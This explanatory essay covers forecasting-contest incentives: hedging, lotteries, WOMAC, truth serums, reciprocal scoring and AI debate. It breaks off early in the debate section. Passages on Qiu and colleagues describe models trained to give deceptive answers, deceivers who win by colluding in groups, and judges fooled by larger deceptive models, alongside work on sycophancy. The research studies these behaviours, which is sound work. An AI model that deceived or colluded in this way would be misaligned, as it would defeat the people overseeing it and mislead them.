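### Protecting a lead

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that even in a long contest, a forecaster who is far better than the rest has a reason to hedge, meaning to report less confidence than they have. Many people assume that honesty is the best policy in a long contest because luck evens out, but that is wrong in this case.

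In their counterexample, an expert knows the true chance of every event, while the others know nothing and always say 50%. Suppose there are ten questions, and the expert is rightly 90% sure of each answer. If the expert reports 90%, winning outright under the Brier score takes at least eight correct answers, which has a 93% chance of happening. If the expert reports 70% instead, it takes only seven, which has a 99% chance. The hedged forecasts have a worse expected penalty, 0.13 per question instead of 0.09, but they make the expert more likely to win.

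With more questions the expert is almost certain to win either way, so hedging gains very little. Still, Monroe and colleagues prove that the incentive never disappears. However long this contest is, it has no equilibrium in which everyone reports something close to their belief. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.)

Hedging also happens in practice. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes leading a World Cup forecasting contest in the mathematics department at York in 2010. With a few games to go, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities than the calculations supported, and noticed that they were almost identical to the bookmakers'. The head of department, who was second, had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities all along, so their forecasts now nearly matched and MacKay's lead was safe. Organisers can prevent this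 by collecting all forecasts before the first game. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less on the leaderboard.

They also found that two evenly matched forecasters, each unsure what the other will report, should report close to what they believe, because each small improvement in score raises the chance of winning by about the same amount. With three or more strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which probably makes exaggeration worthwhile again. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, given enough questions, the best forecaster will usually win even if the reports are dishonest. If so, dishonest reports matter less to an organiser who only wants to find good forecasters than to one who wants to use the forecasts.

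### Lottery tickets

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy in every case if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must sometimes do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to add a lottery. For one question, it works like this:

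1. Give each forecast a score between 0 and 1, for example by subtracting the Brier penalty from 1.
2. Start each of the *n* forecasters with a 1/*n* chance of winning.
3. Add 1/*n* times the difference between the forecaster's own score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw the winner using these chances.

Suppose three forecasters report a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of rain, and it rains. Their scores are 0.99, 0.84 and 0.51, and their chances of winning are about 44%, 36% and 20%. The chances always add up to 100% because any increase in one forecaster's chance is taken from the others.

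In this formula, a forecaster's report affects only their own score, so they have the best chance of winning when their expected score is best. Under a proper rule, that means reporting honestly. In the example of the ten forecasters, reporting 80% would now lower the tenth forecaster's chance of winning from 10% to 9.9%. Dividing each score by the total would also give chances that add up to 100%, but it would give forecasters a reason to be dishonest again, because the total depends on whether it rains.

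For a contest with many questions, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across the questions and draw one winner by lottery using those averages. This gives forecasters a reason to report honestly even when the questions are related. But with *n* contestants, no forecaster can have more than a 2/*n* chance of winning, so in a contest of ten, a perfect forecaster would lose at least 80% of the time.

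Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer a second version that runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honest reporting is strictly the best strategy as long as forecasters think that learning about one question would tell them nothing about the others. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that this guarantee fails when questions are correlated, for example when several depend on the same election.

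The randomness means that a contest needs many more questions to pick a good winner reliably. Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many are enough. Suppose there are 100 contestants, and the organiser wants to be 95% sure that the winner's expected Brier penalty is within 0.1 of the best contestant's. If everyone reports honestly, their formula gives about 1,500 questions for a contest that picks the best total score, and about 440,000 for one with a lottery on each question. These figures cover the worst case, so fewer would often be enough. But Frongillo and colleagues also prove that the number of questions needed with lotteries grows slightly faster than the number of contestants, while with the best total score it grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants.

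A proposed compromise picks the winner in a single draw, in which a forecaster's chance of winning can grow exponentially with their total score. It needs far fewer questions, and reporting anything far from one's real belief is a bad strategy.

A contestant with the best score may find it hard to accept losing a random draw, even one everyone agreed to beforehand, and organisers seem reluctant to use one. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no major competition that has used either method.

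### Scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a contest that discourages dishonesty and finds the best forecaster efficiently, without a lottery. They argue that both are hard because outcomes are a noisy guide to the true probabilities. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a good forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier penalty of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1.

Their method, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), replaces the outcome with an estimate of the true probability. To score Dina's forecast on one question, the organiser sets aside all of Dina's forecasts and the outcome of that question. The organiser uses the outcomes of the other questions to find Dina's most accurate rivals, perhaps the top 5%, and averages their forecasts on this question. Dina's penalty is the squared gap between Dina's forecast and this average. The organiser repeats this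 for every forecaster and question, and the forecaster with the lowest total wins. If the average for the unlikely event was 4%, the forecaster who said 6% gets a penalty of only 0.0004.

The result in the example of the ten forecasters also changes if the organiser compares each person with the average of the other nine. The tenth's honest report then matches that average exactly, and reporting 80% puts the tenth last.

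Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that WOMAC makes people honest covers only an idealised contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities. Under certain assumptions, such as errors that follow a bell curve around the truth, nobody in that contest gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility theorem, which concerned a stronger guarantee, that honesty is strictly best whatever the others do. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the best forecaster is more likely to win when the organiser scores everyone against a less noisy estimate.

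Researchers tested WOMAC on two real tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them, and checked how well those scores predicted the forecasters' ordinary Brier scores on 10 other questions. In both tournaments, WOMAC scores were better predictors than Brier scores from the same questions. This is good evidence that WOMAC finds skill with fewer questions, but past data can't show whether contestants would report honestly if they knew about the method.

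WOMAC also has a drawback in a contest about truth, because it can penalise a contestant for knowing more than the others. Suppose Dina knows something nobody else does and correctly says 99%, while the best of the others say 5%. The Brier score would reward her, but WOMAC would give her a penalty of 0.88. Srinivasan and colleagues answer a related worry, that contestants would try to guess what their rivals will say, by pointing out that the organiser chooses the rivals for their accuracy. This helps when everyone has roughly the same information, but not when one person knows more.

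### How often the best forecaster wins

Even if everyone is honest, the best forecaster can lose. MacKay considers events with a true chance of 50% and compares a perfect forecaster with one who is always off by 10 points. The error worsens the second forecaster's score by 0.01 per question on average, but luck moves it up or down by about 0.1 per question. Over 100 questions, luck moves the average score by about 0.01, as much as the error does, so the worse forecaster still wins about 16% of the time. It takes 400 questions to bring this down to about 2%. By the same calculation, it would take 1,600 questions if the error were 5 points.

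A contest is much less likely to pick the best forecaster when it has many contestants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. With two contestants, one typically off by 10 percentage points and the other by 15, the better one won 78% of the time. Aldous then simulated 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestant never won.

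The best forecasters can lose a competition to worse ones who get lucky. The best say nearly the same thing and get nearly the same score. The others are spread around the true probabilities, and if there are many of them, some will happen to err toward what actually occurs. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster gets a total Brier penalty of exactly 25 on 100 questions. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected penalty of 29, with a standard deviation of 2. Among hundreds of such people, a few will probably get down to about 23 and beat the perfect forecaster.

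The paradox is weaker when nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous set the best contestant's typical error at 10 or 15 points, better forecasters had better chances of winning, though the winners still came from further down the field than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes, as Aldous admits, so their forecasts cover fewer of the combinations that could win by luck. The simulations show that a mediocre forecaster can easily win a large contest, but not how often this happens in practice.

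More questions help only if they provide new information. Witkowski and colleagues give the extreme case of a contest whose questions are all copies of one another, so a thousand provide no more information than one.

### Whether the same forecasters keep winning

The best-known evidence that luck doesn't decide everything comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large study of geopolitical forecasting associated with Tetlock. It called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put top performers into elite teams for the following year. If they had succeeded only by luck, their later forecasts would have been average. Aldous quotes a 2015 paper by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who reported that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

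People chosen for their good luck would have fallen back toward the average. But the elite teams may have helped their members stay accurate, so their accuracy doesn't measure individual skill alone. The result also describes a group of people near the top, so it is much weaker evidence that whoever came first one year was the best.

More recent evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots and compares the best ones with ten professional human forecasters. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecasts with the professionals' on those 99. A bot's rank on some questions predicted its accuracy on others. The team of ten did about as well as the professionals, while teams that included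 dozens of lower-ranked bots did clearly worse.

The summer tournament gave a similar result. The team of ten bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Some names also recur among the top bots. Metaculus listed pgodzinai, MWG, GreeneiBot2, manticAI and histerio as the top five in the last quarter of 2024. Three of them were in the top ten again in spring 2026, with GreeneiBot2 first, manticAI fourth and pgodzinai seventh. If all five had entered and the 173 bots had been ranked at random, we would expect only about 0.3 of the five in the top ten. Developers presumably improved their bots in between, so this is better evidence about the developers than about any particular program.

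The comparison between humans and AI has changed quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had 54 bot-makers competing on 348 questions, and the professionals beat the best bots by a wide margin. Wilson gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament, where zero would mean that they did equally well:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
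| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won all six, but their lead was statistically significant only in the third quarter of 2024 and the first two quarters of 2025. In spring 2026 they did better on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were nearly tied because many of the bots' wins were larger. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot that spring, but only four did in the summer.

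Other comparisons had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, before a Metaculus tournament open to humans had finished, bots held five of the top ten places. Two of them, cassi and manticAI, had also been in the spring top ten for bots. De Neufville has worked with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the standings were public.

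So forecasting skill is real and lasts from one contest to the next, but last year's ranking can go out of date when some contestants are improving this fast.

### What the title is worth

Somebody comes first even when all the contestants are equally good, so winning means little unless we know the margin. MacKay calculates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by about 10 percentage points, their average Brier penalties over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before we can be 95% confident that one is really better. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck. The contest could determine most people's ranks only to within three to five places.

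The spring 2026 bot tournament had many more questions, but the top places were still too close to separate. GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 points per question (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the runner-up averaged 18.3 (13.5 to 23.0). Since zero is roughly the average for the field, we can be confident that both are better than a typical bot, but not that the first is better than the second.

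How scores are combined also affects who wins. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so a bot with one of the five best averages came 41st because it answered only 51 questions. Metaculus uses totals because a high average on a few questions is often luck, and to encourage entrants to answer more questions. But this means the ranking partly rewards participation.

An organiser who wants to know who is accurate can publish the margins between scores and, like the Good Judgment Project, honour a group instead of one person. If there has to be a single winner, the runner-up may have good reason to think they are the better forecaster.

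## Scoring answers when the truth is not available

A contest that asks how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years can't be scored while its competitors are alive. Other questions never get an answer, such as how many lives a government would have saved with a policy it didn't adopt. For some questions, one of the possible outcomes would make the prize worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that will pay a forecaster next quarter for estimating its risk of going bankrupt before then. The forecaster's best strategy is to say zero, because the firm won't be able to pay if it fails.

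Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring answers when the truth is not available. These methods compare each person's report with other people's reports, and are meant to reward telling the truth.

An organiser who can check even a few answers doesn't need methods for scoring without the truth. Suppose contestants estimate the chances that ten published studies will replicate, and the organiser can repeat only one, chosen at random after the forecasts are in. A proper score on that one study still makes honest estimates the best strategy for all ten, because a one-in-ten chance of being scored doesn't change which estimate has the best expected score.

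### Paying people to agree

The simplest method is to reward people for giving the same answer. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored points when their labels matched. It was a cheap way to get labels for training AI systems. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell one lynx from another. Players do best by guessing what most people would say, so they leave out any special knowledge.

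Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects for this by using what one person's opinion implies about another's. Suppose half the papers sent to a journal are good, and reviewers like 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should think it has an 80% chance of being good, so there is a 68% chance that a second reviewer will like it (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the first reviewer dislikes the paper, the chance that the second will like it is 32%. The editor asks only whether the first reviewer liked the paper, turns the answer into a forecast of 68% or 32%, and gives that forecast a Brier penalty based on whether the second reviewer says they liked it.

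If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who liked the paper expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for denying it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but the editor has to know all these percentages, and the reviewers have to believe them.

Honest reporting is also not the only equilibrium. If every reviewer says "liked it" about every paper, the editor learns nothing about the papers, but each reviewer gets a penalty of (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10, less than half the penalty for honest reporting. No reviewer can do better by switching to "disliked it", because the penalty would then be 0.46.

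People do find such equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which online workers played a very simple peer prediction game many times and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on untrue reports that paid more. A control group paid a fixed fee was more truthful. The experiment favoured the fixed fee, because the game was unusually easy to exploit and telling the truth took no effort. When a good answer takes hours of research, people on a fixed fee have little reason to do that work.

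### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the organiser to know what people believed beforehand. Each contestant gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the formula. For a contestant who gives answer *k*, it amounts to

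score = ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, and *g*ₖ is the average prediction of that share, taken as a geometric mean. The *p*ⱼ are the contestant's own predictions, and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses.

The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% choose an answer and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who chose it scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. The other 70% chose an answer with an average prediction of 80%, so they each score ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The less common answer scores higher here, but a common answer can also score well if people underestimate how common it is. The second term rewards good predictions. With α = 1, a contestant who predicted 20% and 80% loses 0.03, and one who predicted 30% and 70% loses nothing.

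Honesty pays because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do. Suppose everyone starts out believing that a film pleased either 80% or 40% of a large audience, with equal chances. Ada enjoyed it, which makes the 80% case twice as likely as the other, so Ada predicts that 67% enjoyed it. Ben didn't, which makes the 40% case three times as likely, so Ben predicts 50%. If everybody else is honest, the first term gives these scores:

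| Answer | Score if 80% enjoyed it | Score if 40% enjoyed it | Ada's expected score | Ben's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Enjoyed it" | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| "Didn't enjoy it" | −0.59 | 0.34 | −0.28 | 0.11 |

Ada and Ben each do best by telling the truth, even though neither knows how many people enjoyed the film and the organiser never finds out whether they are telling the truth about themselves.

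The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that they all treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's in the same way. It also assumes that there are many people, each trying to maximise their expected score and expecting the rest to be honest. Lehmann notes that in publicly available data, respondents often start with very different beliefs. Later versions work with as few as two or three people, but they are more complicated.

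The serum also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero. With α = 1 the scores always add up to zero, so a group that agrees to do this scores the same on average as an honest group.

Most experiments on the serum have not really tested it, because the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most and didn't explain the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it works quite well. In one study by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people who had to give up the money donated 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%, or 47% if they had been told that the serum rewarded honesty. But a false claim about a lie detector might have had the same effect. In another of their experiments, participants saw only their scores, with no promise that honesty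 would pay, and still became less likely to claim that they recognised made-up names. This is better evidence for the serum itself, but few other experiments provide evidence of this kind.

### Surprisingly popular answers

In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same comparison to choose an answer instead of scoring people. Their best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg.

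People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually also know that Philadelphia is a common mistake, so they expect to be outvoted. MIT's research page *Bayesian Truth Serum* calls this meta-knowledge, meaning knowledge of what other people know. People who think Philadelphia is the capital have no particular reason to expect disagreement. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital. Sixty say yes and predict that 75% will agree, while the other 40 say no and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "no" is then 27%, but its actual share is 40%. The method picks "no" because it is more popular than people predicted, and this is the right answer even though most people said yes.

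In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, this method made about 21% fewer errors than taking the majority's answer.

With language models, an organiser may not need to ask for predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out that models' answers are easy to collect in large numbers, so an organiser can use them to estimate how well each model's answer predicts the others'.

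The method relies on the minority knowing something that the majority doesn't. But people can also be wrong and well aware that most others disagree with them. Suppose 10% of people say that NASA faked the Moon landings, and the average prediction of that share is 7%. "Faked" is then surprisingly popular, and the truth serum would give each of them 0.36 for saying it.

### Predicting good forecasters

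Reciprocal scoring is much easier to explain to contestants. The organiser divides forecasters into two separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend using people with good track records in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). If those people expect one another to look for the right answer, each should look for it too.

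Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can lead to more than one outcome. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same figure, the only equilibrium left is for all three to say 500 million.

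A forecaster who has read an obscure article may ignore it because the other group probably hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues propose using large groups whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that one person who finds the article can persuade the rest.

To test whether the method reduces accuracy, they ran an experiment in June 2021 on ten questions that they could check later that month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned online participants to three groups and kept 1,284 after exclusions. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the prizes went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to those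 of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a draw for the same prizes, regardless of accuracy. The table gives errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes, and significantly better than no incentive (p = 0.001). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, it did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03) but better than no incentive. The two incentivised groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

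Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because in the full method both groups would only be predicting each other. Here the superforecasters were competing on real outcomes, so they had a strong incentive to aim at the truth, and participants probably assumed that the panel knew better than they did.

Karger and colleagues' second study did work that way. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would change the number. The teams couldn't communicate with each other, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Afterwards, 12 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though their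 reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average.

Nobody can check most of those forecasts, because the policies are hypothetical. Later research supported some of them, such as the low ranking for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, though they were asked about a stricter order than most American ones.

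*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts of catastrophes, to supplement ordinary scores on questions that someone can settle.

A self-resolving prediction market applies a similar idea to people who forecast one after another. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that can close at random after any forecast and then pays all but a few participants according to how close their forecasts were to the final one. If the final forecast is 80%, someone who forecast *p* gets 0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 80%. The final forecast stands in for the outcome because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and may know more than anyone before.

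### Language models without an answer key

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Peer Elicitation Games, whose score gives no credit for uninformative agreement. One language model answers questions, and several others mark each answer as correct or incorrect. To score two markers against each other, the organiser splits the answers into two batches and makes a two-by-two table for each, counting how often the markers gave each pair of verdicts. The determinant of a table is the product of the two counts where the markers agreed, minus the product of the two where they disagreed. The score is the product of the two determinants.

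Suppose each batch has four answers, and both markers call the same two correct and the other two incorrect. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the score is 16. If both markers call everything correct, each determinant is 4 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so the score is 0. But if one marker reverses every verdict in the first example, each determinant is −4, and the score is again 16. This is because the score measures how much one marker's verdicts reveal about the other's, and consistently reversed verdicts reveal as much as honest ones. Chen and colleagues deal with this by starting the models near honest behaviour and limiting how far they can move.

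The test used three markers of about 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, the markers' majority verdict reached 70.7% accuracy, against 60.0% for the best rival method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it reached 87.0%, against 78.0%. The weaker markers improved most. One went from 57.2% to 86.2% on ARC-Challenge, while the strongest went from 82.9% to 85.0%. On GPQA, which has very hard science questions with four options each, the method reached only 22.5%, which was better than its rivals but below the 25% expected from random guessing.

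Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a stronger result, on models that were trying to deceive. They use a small model, the "expert", to guess what model B will say, before and after it sees model A's answer. A's score is

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to B's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, A scores ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. The expert doesn't need to know whether either answer is right.

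Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but this method worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. This may be because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies more on what A says, so a misleading answer makes its guesses worse than it would a strong expert's.

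The correlation between a model's average score and its actual accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a model out of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They sampled several answers from the model for each question and scored them against one another, without using the correct answers. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues say the serum is meant to elicit what the model believes, not what is true. Accuracy rose because the model already believed the right answer to most of the questions.

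### When everyone is wrong together

The main criticism of all these methods is that they measure informed agreement, not truth. The scores depend only on what people report, so if people would report the same things whether a claim was true or false, the scores would be the same too.

In the wind contest, suppose all the contestants read the jammed anemometer, believe it, and report that the air is still. Reciprocal scoring gives them all full marks because they agree, just as it would if the air really were still. A contestant who felt a gust but expects the others to trust the anemometer does best by also reporting no wind. The score is reliable, as the anemometer is, but it is valid only if something connects the reports to the wind.

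Karger and colleagues' forecasters made a much milder shared error of this kind. Their median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. Someone who had correctly said 379,000 would have lost money for being too far from the other team. The forecasters had given roughly a 25% chance of a number that high. Still, the close agreement between the teams did not prevent both from being too low.

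Collective deception has a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants, some instructed to deceive. With one expert, deceivers lost to honest participants when they were a minority but won when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert was harder to fool, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceivers.

Defenders reply that people's errors usually differ because they have different information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives the standard explanation that averaging forecasts works because partly independent errors cancel out while shared information remains. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports this for AI, reporting that agreement among different models picked better answers on seven benchmarks than a single model judging its own answers. If the truth is the main thing that people's evidence has in common, it is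 also the easiest thing for them to agree on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes this case for reciprocal scoring, where the most accurate answer is the natural one for teams to converge on if they expect one another to try to be accurate.

This is a good reply when the contestants have separate sources of evidence, but that is becoming harder to arrange. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that many forecasters may now privately consult the same AI system, which would then act as the jammed dial. AI models with the same training data or design also tend to fail on the same questions, according to work that *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) summarises. Chen and colleagues assume that their markers' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, because the models run separately. But running models separately doesn't remove mistakes they both learned in training, and one of the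 three markers was the same model that wrote the answers, while another was a DeepSeek model built on the same Qwen family.

Another defence is that a shared error need not be universal. The surprisingly popular method correctly identified Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania, even though most of the crowd thought it was Philadelphia, because enough people knew the answer and knew that they were outnumbered. This is an advantage over voting, but it doesn't help when nobody knows the answer. Defenders can also say that the alternative is usually to ask people without giving them a reason to try, which produced the worst forecasts in Karger and colleagues' experiment. Rorty, who thought that inquirers could only justify their beliefs to other people, might have denied that scoring answers without access to the truth leaves anything out.

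A contest can have a winner even when nobody can measure the truth, if the contestants accept a score based on one another's reports. To check whether the winner is also accurate, the organiser can mix in some questions with known answers, without telling contestants which they are, and see whether higher scores go with greater accuracy on those questions. This works only if the checkable questions resemble the others. Karger and colleagues tested their method on events less than a month away, which provides little evidence about forecasts for the next century. An organiser who tested Qiu and colleagues' score on mathematics and then used it for a general knowledge contest would have tended to give the prize to a less accurate model.

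## Letting a judge decide between opposing arguments

Under reciprocal scoring, a contestant who felt a gust of wind has a reason to keep quiet if everyone else trusts the jammed anemometer. The organiser could instead have the contestants argue in front of a judge and give the prize to whoever convinces the judge, who doesn't need to know anything about the wind beforehand. But winning is evidence of being right only if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, by enough to outweigh differences in how well the contestants argue.

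### Debating contests

Student debating contests judge persuasiveness rather than truth. At the world championships for university teams, the organisers announce the topic 15 minutes before the debate, along with a draw that assigns each team a side. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) tells judges to compare how persuasive the teams were. WSDC, the world championships for school teams, asks judges to decide, as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would, which team best persuaded them by reasoned argument.

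In each round of a debating tournament, the teams in every room debate the same motion. If the side in favour wins in some rooms and loses in others, the verdicts can't all show which side is right. They show who argued better in each room, which is what the organisers want to know.

The verdicts from many rooms may still provide some evidence about the motion. Because a draw assigns the sides, good teams should argue each side about equally often. If the side in favour wins in 80 rooms out of 100, it probably had the easier case to argue. That may be because the motion is right, or because it fits what the judges already believed. The draw evens out skill, but it doesn't show whether the true side is easier to argue.

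### A debate meant to reward truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest between two AI systems as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to check, in the hope that the truth would win. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Unlike student debaters, the systems choose what to argue for, and they may both give the same answer.

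In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could have been misled if the debate had stopped earlier, but it continues until neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

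The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test, but they also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game in which the judge is a fast computer program.

Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many are in each half. There are 15 up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, so if her numbers add up to 26, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong half, Alice splits it in two, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which takes at most seven splits. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. A dispute about the primes up to a billion billion would take at most 60 splits. The judge does only some addition and one primality test, and Alice's only safe strategy is to give the right total at the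 start.

By the theorem, every problem in a class called PSPACE has a fast judge for which debate gives the right answer under optimal play. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Without an opponent, a fast judge can only check answers that come with a short proof, and the class of problems with such answers is believed to be much smaller. Debate works for PSPACE problems because they have the same structure as the semantic games between a verifier and a falsifier. Each problem amounts to asking whether Alice can make a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she can make a further statement, and so on, that makes the judge say yes.

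Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits but couldn't see the image. Two other programs could see it and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest one won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made the judge's job much easier than in a debate in words.

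### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half Alice got wrong. Optimal play assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always work this out.

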